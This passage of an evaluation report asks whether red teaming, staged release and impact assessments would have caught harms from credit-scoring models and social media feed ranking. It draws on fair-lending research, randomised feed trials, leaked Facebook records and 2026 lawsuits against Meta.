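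Now require the bank to approve both groups at the same rate. Imagine a majority group of 400 people, of whom 60% have a 95% chance of repaying, another 10% have an 85% chance, and the rest are poor risks. The minority group has 100 people:

| Chance of repaying | People in minority group | Expected score change per loan | Total change if all get loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | +63.75 | +637.5 |
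| 85% | 10 | +41.25 | +412.5 |
| 50% | 40 | −37.5 | −1,500 |
| 30% | 40 | −82.5 | −3,300 |

Without a rule requiring equal approval rates, the bank lends to 70% of the majority and 20% of the minority, and the minority's average score, counting those who get no loan, rises by 10.5 points. Under the rule, the bank could cut majority lending to 20%, but it would lose many good customers. It does better by approving 60% of each group, which means lending to the 40 minority applicants who have only an even chance of repaying. The ratio of approval rates is then 100%, but the minority's average score falls by 4.5 points.

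The numbers in the table are made up, but Liu and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. When they applied their model to FICO data from 2003, equal approval rates could lower the average score of Black borrowers. They also examined equalising approval rates only among people who would repay, which can cause harm too, but in some situations avoids the harm that equal approval rates cause.

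This result has limits. The model assumes that a refusal doesn't affect a person's credit score, and it uses the score to measure how well someone is doing, though a family might reasonably accept a slightly worse credit record to get a house. Equal approval rates are also less likely to do damage if the bank has been underestimating the group's ability to repay. Finally, the model covers only one round of lending. *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019) simulates many rounds, in which equal approval rates temporarily harm the advantaged group but eventually leave both groups better off.

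A lender can make this calculation in advance because its records show how past borrowers' scores changed after they repaid or defaulted. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) describes a method for building a limit on such later harm into a model's training. But someone has to think of checking for the harm, and a lender that has just achieved equal approval rates has little reason to suspect it has made things worse.

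### The Apple Card complaints

Apple and Goldman Sachs launched a credit card in August 2019. That November a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar experience, and the story quickly became a well-known example of a sexist algorithm.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated using data on nearly 400,000 applicants from the state. Its analysts used regression, which compares people while holding other recorded facts constant, and found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. They found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or through disparate impact. The bank could also explain each decision that had led to a complaint to the department. Couples who thought of their finances as shared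 often had quite different credit histories, for instance because only one partner was named on the mortgage.

This case shows how a test can raise a false alarm. A red team that submitted applications from married couples before the launch would probably have found the same startling gaps and reported sex discrimination. Goldman already had a fair-lending programme that checked its model, and the regulator's much larger analysis found no violation either. Statistics from the whole pool of applicants were a better guide than a handful of striking examples, at least on the legal question.

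It is harder to say whether this was a false alarm in a broader sense. The regression holds credit history constant, so it leaves out any disadvantage that comes through credit history. If wives are more often left off the mortgage, they will have thinner credit files and lower limits, and the regression will still show equal treatment. The department gave no overall approval rates or credit limits for women and men, so it is impossible to tell whether a simple ratio would have flagged a disparity. It did warn that lawful scoring can "reflect and perpetuate societal inequality".

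The investigators also found faults in the launch. Customer service staff could not explain the limits, and customers had to wait six months before appealing. Goldman dropped the waiting period within days of the complaints and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'. A small first release would probably have exposed the poor explanations, since they bothered customers almost at once. To better assess applicants with little credit history, the bank also let some of them share their record of buying Apple devices. It stopped after concluding that the extra data didn't improve its predictions.

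### Testing depends on supervision

Banks do this testing largely because of legal pressure. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that without the legal risk, the institution wouldn't review its models for discrimination at all. Everyone they interviewed at institutions covered by the lending laws described a dedicated fair-lending team, while firms outside those laws often had nothing comparable. The pressure came mainly from examiners and less from lawsuits. Examiners can visit a bank and inspect its records without waiting for a complaint. Employment law has no equivalent, since the federal agency responsible for it acts almost entirely on complaints.

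Supervision also affected what the banks did not test. One engineer said that firms tested mainly for discrimination by race and sex, although the law protects several other groups, because regulators seemed satisfied with that. Supervision does not cover companies that sell credit scores, so each lender that uses a score has to test it, but the company that designed it does not.

A finding doesn't oblige anyone to change the model. The fair-lending team only advises, and executives may decide that a less discriminatory model costs too much and accept the legal risk. At some banks, model builders aren't allowed to see the results of the fairness tests, in case they use applicants' race to adjust the model. They are told only that they must change something. One lawyer's institution often skipped statistical testing for ordinary models built on ordinary credit data, on the grounds that it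 would not know what to change. Elsewhere, staff spent much of their effort on documents to satisfy examiners. A co-author of the study writes in Elicitation's *(Un)supervised* that having a fair-lending team did not necessarily change which models a firm used. Nobody knows how much discrimination there would have been without the fair-lending programmes.

The federal government is now withdrawing much of this pressure. On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a rule, effective from 21 July, that removes disparate impact from the regulation implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The regulation had included that standard since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center. According to KPMG (2026), the bureau now reads the Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex as excluding a policy's unintended effects. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*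 (2026) reports that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after receiving roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The bureau had already told staff to stop bringing cases or conducting bias reviews based solely on statistics.

Disparate impact remains part of American law. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and states such as California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep their own strict rules (American Banker, *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*). Courts have consistently read the 1974 Act as covering disparate impact, and it is unclear whether they will accept the bureau's new reading. But a lender offering credit cards or car loans in a state without such rules now has much less reason to run the tests. The tests work as well as they did before July, but if the interviewees are right about why banks ran them, some banks will stop.

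### Ratings

The harms rated here are that lenders refuse Black and Hispanic applicants more often and charge them more, and that credit scores are less accurate for people with little credit history. The ratings don't depend on whether a lender could justify a disparity in court.

| Practice | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Could have flagged | A fair-lending lawyer on the team would have asked for refusal rates by race. Testers who only tried out individual applications would have found little, because the score ignores race, and might have raised false alarms like those over the Apple Card. |
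| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Would have missed | A more accurate guess about who will repay a loan gives nobody the means to cause a catastrophe. |
| Staged release | Could have flagged | A trial with a few thousand mortgage applicants would have shown unequal approvals within months if the lender compared groups. Differences in accuracy would have taken a year or more to appear, because borrowers need time to default. |
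| Impact assessment | Would have flagged unequal approvals; could have flagged the rest | A supervised lender's fair-lending review is close to an impact assessment, and comparing approvals by race is a normal part of it for important models. Finding the accuracy gap or the later fall in scores would have needed extra tests. A general questionnaire without loan records would have found much less. |

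## Randomised experiments: recommender feeds

Social media companies have no record of which users a feed made angrier or more hostile, whereas lenders can check credit scores against what past borrowers repaid. Comparing heavy users with light ones gives weak evidence, since unhappy people may scroll more. The strongest test a company can run is a randomised trial, such as an A/B test of a new ranking against the old one. Outside researchers could not run such trials before the feeds were widely used, but they have since run several on the mature products. The results give a fair idea of what an early trial would have found.

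### What the ranking selects

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, lay out the steps by which a feed chooses its contents. Software removes posts that break the platform's rules, gathers a shortlist (a few hundred videos, in YouTube's case) and scores each item for the particular user. Under engagement-based ranking, the score comes from predictions of what the user will do. Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten such predictions, including whether the user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A simple version of the score is

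w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of reaction, and each w is the weight the company gives it. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10. A holiday photo with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10, or 0.20. A political insult with a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.30, or 0.34, so it ranks above the photo whether or not the replies are friendly.

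Milli and colleagues measured how this kind of ranking changed real feeds. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each person, the ten that the ranking would have shown first and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all the tweets in random order. Because each person judged both sets, the comparison accounts for some people choosing to follow angry accounts.

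The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (based on the variation among chronological tweets). For political tweets, the gap was 0.75 standard deviations. Ranked tweets also contained more hostility between political camps, and reading them made participants feel worse about their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones.

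A company could easily have run this test before a launch, with a prototype of the ranking, several hundred volunteers and about two weeks. But Twitter's own A/B tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so a team watching the usual engagement metrics would have judged it a success. It is also unclear how to fix the ranking. When the researchers reordered the tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because tweets from the other political side disappeared.

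### Switching the ranking off

Participants gave those reactions straight after reading each tweet. It is harder to tell whether months of such posts change people's politics. The largest attempt to find out took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, when Meta, which owns both, worked with 17 outside academics. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) quotes the project's independent observer, Michael Wagner, who thought that Meta's control of the agenda had made the researchers less independent but that the studies were rigorous.

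In the best-known trial, the political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) moved randomly chosen volunteers to a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, the uncivil content they saw fell by almost half, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds. At the end, they were no less polarised, no better informed and no more likely to vote than users who kept the ranked feed.

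Guess's team also removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds for three months. According to *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), this substantially cut the political news people saw, including news from untrustworthy sources, and reduced their knowledge of current events. Polarisation did not measurably change. Another trial cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no effect on any of eight attitude measures. Removing political advertisements from the feeds of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users for six weeks made no detectable difference either (*The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*). Princeton SPIA (2023) reported Guess's conclusion that ranking substantially shapes what people see but that there is limited evidence it affects their politics.

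If a pre-launch trial had produced these results, Facebook would have had good grounds to go ahead. But Guess and colleagues did not use Facebook's ordinary feed for comparison. During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency changes to its ranking, meant to limit untrustworthy news after the election, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their published study. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period after the election.

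In the original study, the ranked feed had 41% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. If the chronological level is set at 100, the ranked feed was at 59. Had the emergency measures cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout, ordinary ranking would have been at about 78, a gap of 22%. This correction is rough, partly because the two studies defined "untrustworthy" differently. It may be too large, because the measures can have affected only about the last seven of the thirteen weeks, or too small, because a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of their effect.

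Even after this correction, Facebook's ranking showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, which counts against a common criticism of it. Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that another ranking system might give different results. More importantly, if a company tests a feed with temporary safeguards and later removes them, it has tested a different product from the one people use, and outsiders have no way to know. The exact dates and effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public.

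### Switching it on

Everyone in the 2020 trials already used Facebook or Instagram and had seen ranked feeds for years. If a ranked feed changes people mainly in their first months of using it, removing it later may not change them back. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test the effect of introducing one because X (formerly Twitter) let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to stay on one or the other, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Roughly a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could switch ranking on for them.

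Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's political opinions to the right. Among those who switched, 25% considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Turning the ranking off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it.

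The likely reason is that the ranking changed whom people followed. It showed users more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and people new to it began following conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranking contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't. The two groups of users may also differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure, since choosing the chronological feed takes some effort.

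Before a launch, everyone is on the old feed, so an evaluator at Twitter in early 2016 would have been switching the ranking on. They would have had a better chance of seeing an effect than the researchers who switched Facebook's ranking off in 2020. The evaluator might also have seen the political lean. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking favoured right-wing content when it was introduced, long before Elon Musk bought the company. People will disagree about whether a shift to the right is a harm, but a company would presumably want to know that its feed had unintentionally changed people's minds about a war.

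Neither X's ranking nor Facebook's made people more hostile to the other party, but a different experiment on X did change hostility, in about a week. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people in the summer of 2024. A language model identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as contempt for the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and added extra ones to other people's feeds.

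Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw less of this material were about 2 degrees warmer than their comparison group, and people who saw more were about 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be close to zero. The researchers estimate that each shift is about as large as three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. People who saw fewer of these posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

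Piccardi and colleagues chose the posts for their hostility, whereas switching a whole ranking on or off changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. In the 2020 trial, the chronological feed showed users less incivility but more untrustworthy content. The platforms also differ in how much politics users see. Links to political news made up only 3.9% of what American adults saw on Facebook around the 2020 election, while about a third of the posts seen by participants in the Piccardi study were about politics or social issues. The second figure is somewhat inflated because the study excluded people with almost no politics in their feeds.

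Reordering the posts made no measurable difference to how long people spent on X or how often they reposted. That is encouraging for anyone who wants platforms to make the change, but it also means that an ordinary A/B test of engagement would have missed the effect on hostility. Detecting it required asking people how they felt about the other party.

### Averages and rare harms

The broadest comparison is between using a platform and leaving it. In *The welfare effects of social media*, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020) recruited more than 2,700 American Facebook users and paid a random group of them to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online overall, and their political views became less polarised. A trial like this measures the combined effect of everything on Facebook, including friends,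 groups and advertising, so it can't show how much the feed's ranking contributed. Researchers also couldn't have run it before launch, because it requires existing users.

An average effect can hide a much larger effect in one group. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger pair of trials from the 2020 election. According to the abstract, reproduced on Slashdot, leaving for six weeks rather than one improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Both effects are tiny, but the Instagram effect seemed to come from women under 25. If they had made up 15% of the participants (an invented figure) and nobody else had benefited, their improvement would have been 0.041/0.15, or 0.27 standard deviations, which is not tiny. The researchers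 call this analysis exploratory, because searching through enough subgroups will usually turn up one that stands out by chance. An evaluator who had named young women as a group of concern before the trial would have had stronger evidence.

Even a huge trial can miss a rare harm. Suppose that serious self-injury, for example, happens to 10 users in a million under the old feed and 15 in a million under the new one. In a trial with a million people in each group, there would be about 10 cases in one and 15 in the other. Chance alone often produces a gap of five, so the result would be weak evidence that the new feed was more harmful. Across two billion users, the same difference in rates would mean 10,000 more people harmed.

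Violence is even harder to detect this way. All these trials took place in the United States, and Facebook could not have learned from any of them how its feed would affect Myanmar, where the alleged harm was to people who might never have opened the app.

### When the comparison group changes too

Another weakness of randomised feed trials is that both groups draw on the same supply of posts. Once publishers learn which posts a new ranking promotes, they write more of them, as some political parties reportedly did after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018. People in the comparison group then see those posts too. Treating some people therefore changes outcomes for the others, which statisticians call interference, and comparing the groups misstates the full effect of the new ranking.

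Suppose that 10% of all posts are angry and that the old feed shows posts in the same proportions as publishers write them. The new ranking shows angry posts at 1.5 times their share of all posts. If every user were on the new ranking, publishers would respond by doubling the angry share of their posts, to 20%. If only a fraction of users are on it, the angry share rises by that fraction of 10 percentage points.

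| Users on the new ranking | Angry share of posts written | Angry share seen on old feed | Angry share seen on new feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | – |
| 5% | 10.5% | 10.5% | 15.75% |
| 50% | 15% | 15% | 22.5% |
| All | 20% | – | 30% |

A full launch raises the angry share of what users see by 20 points, from 10% to 30%. In a trial on 5% of users, the share is 15.75% in the treatment group and 10.5% in the control group. The difference is only 5.25 points, about a quarter of the full effect, because publishers have hardly begun to react to such a small audience and the few changes they do make reach both groups.

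A bigger trial helps less than one might expect. With half of users on the new ranking, the difference is still only 7.5 points, because the comparison group now sees 15% angry posts. These numbers are invented. If publishers didn't react at all, the small trial would be accurate.

Nobody has measured how strongly publishers react to ranking across a whole platform. Milli and colleagues note that their snapshot of Twitter may understate the ranking's long-term effects, because seven years of ranking could already have changed what people tweeted. The 2020 trials had a similar problem, because people on the chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds Facebook was ranking. Iyer lists this among the researchers' own explanations for finding so little effect.

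A company could avoid much of this problem by launching in a whole country, preferably one whose publishers write mostly for a local audience, and comparing it with similar countries that kept the old feed. For example, it could launch in Norway, where newspapers would adapt to the new ranking, and use Denmark, where they wouldn't, as the comparison. But few countries are suitable, and an election or a recession in one of them could hide the effect. Publishers may also take a year to adapt, which is a long time to hold back a profitable product.

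### What test accounts would have found

Red-teamers can test a feed without waiting for real users. They can open accounts with invented ages and interests, have each one scroll, pause and click according to a script, and record what the feed recommends next. Meßmer and Degeling explain how to turn a vague worry into something testable. "Harm to mental well-being" becomes a specific person (a young adult in a crisis), harm (being shown a lot of self-harm content) and part of the product (the main timeline). A tester might then have one account linger on sad videos and another on football, and count how many of the next 500 recommendations to each involve self-harm.

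*8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) pooled 151 audits, from 33 papers, of recommender systems on YouTube, TikTok, Twitter, Facebook and other services. On average, 8–10% of recommendations were potentially harmful, a category that included misinformation, extremism, discrimination and content unsafe for children. The rate hardly varied with the platform or the type of risk. About a quarter of recommendations steered people away from harm. Some audits found spirals in which one bad recommendation led to more, but spirals of good recommendations were more likely.

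At that rate, somebody who looks at 30 posts in a sitting sees two or three harmful ones, so a red team would have had little trouble finding them. Judging their significance would have been much harder. Hilbert and colleagues make no claim about how severe the harm is or whether the recommendations cause any. They compare the rate with the roughly 7% of food samples that American regulators allow to be defective, but this doesn't settle the matter, because distressing videos and defective food have little in common. A count of bad recommendations also needs a baseline, because the ranking has added nothing if 8% of what a user's friends post is harmful anyway.

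For years, many people believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down a "rabbit hole" towards political extremism. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Testing with a scripted account that clicks whatever comes next can therefore mislead, because it can show that recommendations lead to extreme channels but not how many real people follow them there.

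Testing would also have taken time, because a feed that learns from behaviour has no data on how a new account behaves. Testers would have had to keep their accounts active for days or weeks, and on Facebook in 2006 they would have needed invented friends too. These accounts could have revealed that a ranking favoured hostile posts, but not whether the feed changed real users' attitudes or worsened their moods.

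### How much harm do feeds do?

Meta presented the 2020 results as evidence that its platforms do little to polarise people. Some of the researchers strongly disagreed, as did Wagner. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they and officials at *Science*, which published three of the papers, said Meta was overstating or mischaracterising some of the findings. Meta reportedly asked *Science* to add a question mark to the headline of its coverage, "Wired to Split".

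People who doubt that feeds do much harm have considerable evidence. Several large, careful trials changed what people saw for months without changing their politics. Persuasion is difficult, particularly during an election campaign that people also follow on television and discuss with their families. When an experiment finds an effect, it is usually small, and nobody has shown that a shift of 2 degrees on a 100-point scale changes how anyone votes or treats a neighbour.

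The other side answers that small effects add up when billions of people use a product daily for years, and that the trials leave out any effects ranking had on publishers, politicians and users in their first months. The 2020 volunteers were also unusual. Only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation to the reshares study agreed to take part, and those who kept their normal feed used Facebook 73% more than the average American user. Neither side's case fits all the results. The trials give fairly good evidence against a large, quick effect of ranking on the average adult's hostility to the other party, but poor evidence about slow effects on a whole society.

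Most studies find a weak negative correlation between social media use and well-being, of about −0.12, so one accounts for 1% to 2% of the variation in the other. Hilbert and colleagues observe that the correlation between childhood lead exposure and adult IQ is about as weak, and governments have regulated lead for decades. The comparison only works if social media causes lower well-being, as lead causes brain damage. The share of American high-school girls who had seriously considered suicide rose from 19% in 2011 to 30% in 2021, but those years include the pandemic as well as the spread of smartphones and ranked feeds. Adolescents may be more susceptible than adults, but all the trials described above recruited adults.

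### Ratings

The harms rated here are the promotion of angry and hostile posts, political polarisation, damage to teenagers' mental health, and the spread of hatred in Myanmar. Some of these harms are disputed, and for those the ratings reflect whether a practice would have raised the harm as a serious possibility.

| Practice | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Could have flagged hostile posts and risks to teenagers; would have missed polarisation | Test accounts with the right scripts would have turned up harmful recommendations. They can't show a change in anyone's attitudes. Finding the danger in Myanmar would have taken testers who read Burmese. |
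| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Would have missed nearly all of it | The possible exception is deliberate incitement in Myanmar, under Google DeepMind's manipulation category. |
| Staged release | Could have flagged hostile posts and some effects on attitudes; would have missed Myanmar | A normal A/B test measures engagement, and these rankings raised it. A trial that also surveyed users would have found angrier feeds within weeks. It would have needed whole countries to capture publishers' reactions, and an American trial could not have revealed a risk of violence elsewhere. |
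| Impact assessment | Could have flagged | An assessor who had to consider public debate and teenagers' health could have listed most of these harms, but without trial data could only have guessed at their size. |

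## Internal company records: what was known and what was done

Many reports by Facebook's own researchers have leaked or come out in court. They make it possible to separate harms the company hadn't noticed from harms that staff reported and executives left in place. Better testing could help with unnoticed harms, but it would do little about the others, because the company already knew about them.

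### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He cited research linking passive viewing, especially of video, to lower well-being, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site. Facebook also had a less publicised motive, according to Hagey and Horwitz in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier*, a Wall Street Journal investigation based on leaked documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

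To measure success, staff gave points to each response a post received, and they organised the feed to earn as many points as possible. A like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Here is an invented example that leaves out the multipliers:

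| | Points each | Recipe | Argument about immigration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Total responses | | 212 | 65 |
| Total points | | 310 | 620 |

The argument gets fewer than a third as many responses as the recipe but scores twice as many points, even if most of the comments are insults.

As Facebook had predicted, people spent less time on the site and many publishers lost traffic. BuzzFeed's traffic fell 13% in the first half of 2018, and Breitbart's fell 46%. Tests that August showed that the change had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. But in repeated surveys by the company's data scientists that summer, many users said their feeds had got worse.

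In the autumn Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list mocking things that white people say. It had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's videos and articles on self-care got little attention.

Two Facebook researchers reported in April 2019 that political parties had adapted too. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints. None of these witnesses was neutral, since Peretti had lost traffic and the parties had an obvious reason to blame Facebook for their own negative posts. But the complaint is hard to dismiss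 because so many unconnected people made it. Facebook's data scientists had also concluded that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts.

That same month a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Colleagues later focused on a part of the formula that promoted posts that people further down the reshare chain were likely to comment on or share. Reducing this boost cut the spread of false content in early tests, and in spring 2020 Facebook made the change for civic and health posts.

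Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other content. According to her April 2020 memo, he was willing to test the idea but not to launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the company's measure of meaningful interactions. In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Staff saw signs of trouble within about six months of the change, but even the partial fix took more than two years.

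A wider fix might not have reduced polarisation much, since even removing all reshares had no measurable effect on it in the 2020 trial. Stepanov recorded Zuckerberg's objection as being about engagement, not about whether the fix would work.

### What Facebook knew before the change

*Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes related problems that Facebook's researchers had already found. In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company, reported that extremist content was thriving in more than a third of large German political groups. According to her presentation, Facebook's own recommendation tools were responsible for 64% of all extremist group joins. In 2017 staff working on fake news and spam noticed that a small number of extremely active users, who were far more partisan than average, had a disproportionate influence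 on the ranking. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts influenced the ranking much more than someone who interacted with 15.

Carlos Gomez Uribe, who led the News Feed integrity team, wanted to reduce these users' influence. Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, and other executives objected that this could penalise harmless enthusiasts, such as a Girl Scout troop promoting its cookies. People briefed on the decision said Zuckerberg approved the plan but cut its strength by 80%, and asked staff not to bring him anything like it again. Kaplan later said he didn't remember the Girl Scout example but had been concerned about publishers with enthusiastic followings.

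The executives had some good reasons for caution. Facebook had found more far-right than far-left publishers and accounts in the United States, so even a neutral rule against clickbait reduced the reach of conservative material more. Lindsey Shepard, who helped set up the company's review process for such proposals, thought it reasonable to worry that engineers might let their own politics influence the platform. Uribe, who left within the year, replied that executives were focusing too narrowly on American politics, since in other countries his proposals affected the left more.

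Before the 2018 change, Facebook knew that its recommendations could promote extremism and that counting engagement gave partisans extra influence. Neither newspaper investigation mentions anyone who predicted that publishers and parties would respond by writing angrier posts. James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. An ordinary A/B test would probably have missed the response from publishers and parties too, because of interference.

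Facebook therefore probably did not foresee before launch that posts would turn angrier, but it had good evidence of this harm by April 2019 and left most of the ranking in place. An assessor who knew about both earlier findings in December 2017 might have asked what would happen once a comment counted as much as thirty likes, though that question is much easier to think of in hindsight.

### Project Mercury

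Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, also studied its effect on people's moods. In 2019 it began Project Mercury to examine how its apps affected polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social life, according to LegalReader's *Lawsuit* (2025). The following year, Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. These people said they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less.

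This account comes from internal documents quoted by lawyers for American school districts in a court brief of November 2025, *Plaintiffs' Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment*. The lawyers allege that Meta then stopped further work and declared internally that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the results. According to Reuters' *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025), one staff researcher wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that staying silent would be like tobacco companies hiding what they knew about cigarettes. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

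Meta's objection is serious. Participants know they have quit Facebook, so those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. But this justified improving the study, for example by asking people beforehand what they expected, not abandoning the question. The alleged result is also plausible, since a larger trial around the 2020 election found that people who deactivated Facebook felt slightly better. Reuters doesn't report how large Mercury's effects were. If they were as small as those in that trial, the secret would be much less dramatic than the lawyers' description suggests.

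The lawyers also accuse Meta of telling Congress that it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls, despite having this evidence. The findings quoted in the news reports aren't specific to girls, so they wouldn't have settled that question, but they would have been a good reason to repeat the study with teenagers.

### The verdicts of March 2026

Two American juries ruled against Meta in the same week. On 24 March a New Mexico jury ordered it to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The jurors decided that Meta knew it was damaging young users' mental health, and that it had hidden what it knew about the sexual exploitation of children on its apps. In August the judge ordered the company to pay another $567 million, including $420 million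 to fund treatment for young people, according to CBS News' *New Mexico court orders Meta and Instagram to pay $567M to address* (2026).

The Los Angeles case concerned a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

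American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so the woman's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay. The Los Angeles verdict is therefore weak evidence about ranking, and it doesn't establish how often such harm occurs. The New Mexico verdict is more relevant to what Meta knew, because it concerned how the company's public statements differed from what it knew internally.

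In August, a group of states took Meta to trial in a federal court in Oakland. A former Meta data scientist told the jury about an optional Instagram reminder to take a break, as Stanciuc reports in *Two teens in a thousand used it. Meta kept it opt-in* (2026). Here too, staff had proposed a possible remedy, turning the reminder on by default, but the company rejected it because of the effect on its core metrics.

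That trial ended early when Meta settled before Zuckerberg's expected testimony. Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial over teen social* (2026) puts the value at $17 billion. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion and adds that Meta agreed to change how its apps work for teenagers. A second Los Angeles trial began in late October, but Meta settled within days. Snap, the last remaining defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial testing claims social media caused* (2026).

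Meta lost a separate New Mexico case over what it had told users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. In October a judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, and the company said it would appeal.

These sums put very different amounts of pressure on a company. Facebook took in about $86 billion in 2020, so at that rate the $6 million Los Angeles award is less than an hour's revenue. The settlement with the states is worth about a fifth of that year's revenue, which gives executives a much stronger reason to act on the next warning.

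### Gaps in leaked and court records

Whistleblowers and plaintiffs' lawyers choose the documents that best support their case. Staff at a large company warn about many launches, and some of those warnings must turn out to be wrong. A memo that correctly predicted a harm doesn't show how often its author raised false alarms.

News reports of legal documents can also contain mistakes. Reuters' first article on Project Mercury described a study of both Facebook and Instagram. The version published the next day, Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), mentions only Facebook. At a full trial, the company can challenge such claims and produce its own documents, but most of these cases have settled, leaving many disputed facts unresolved.

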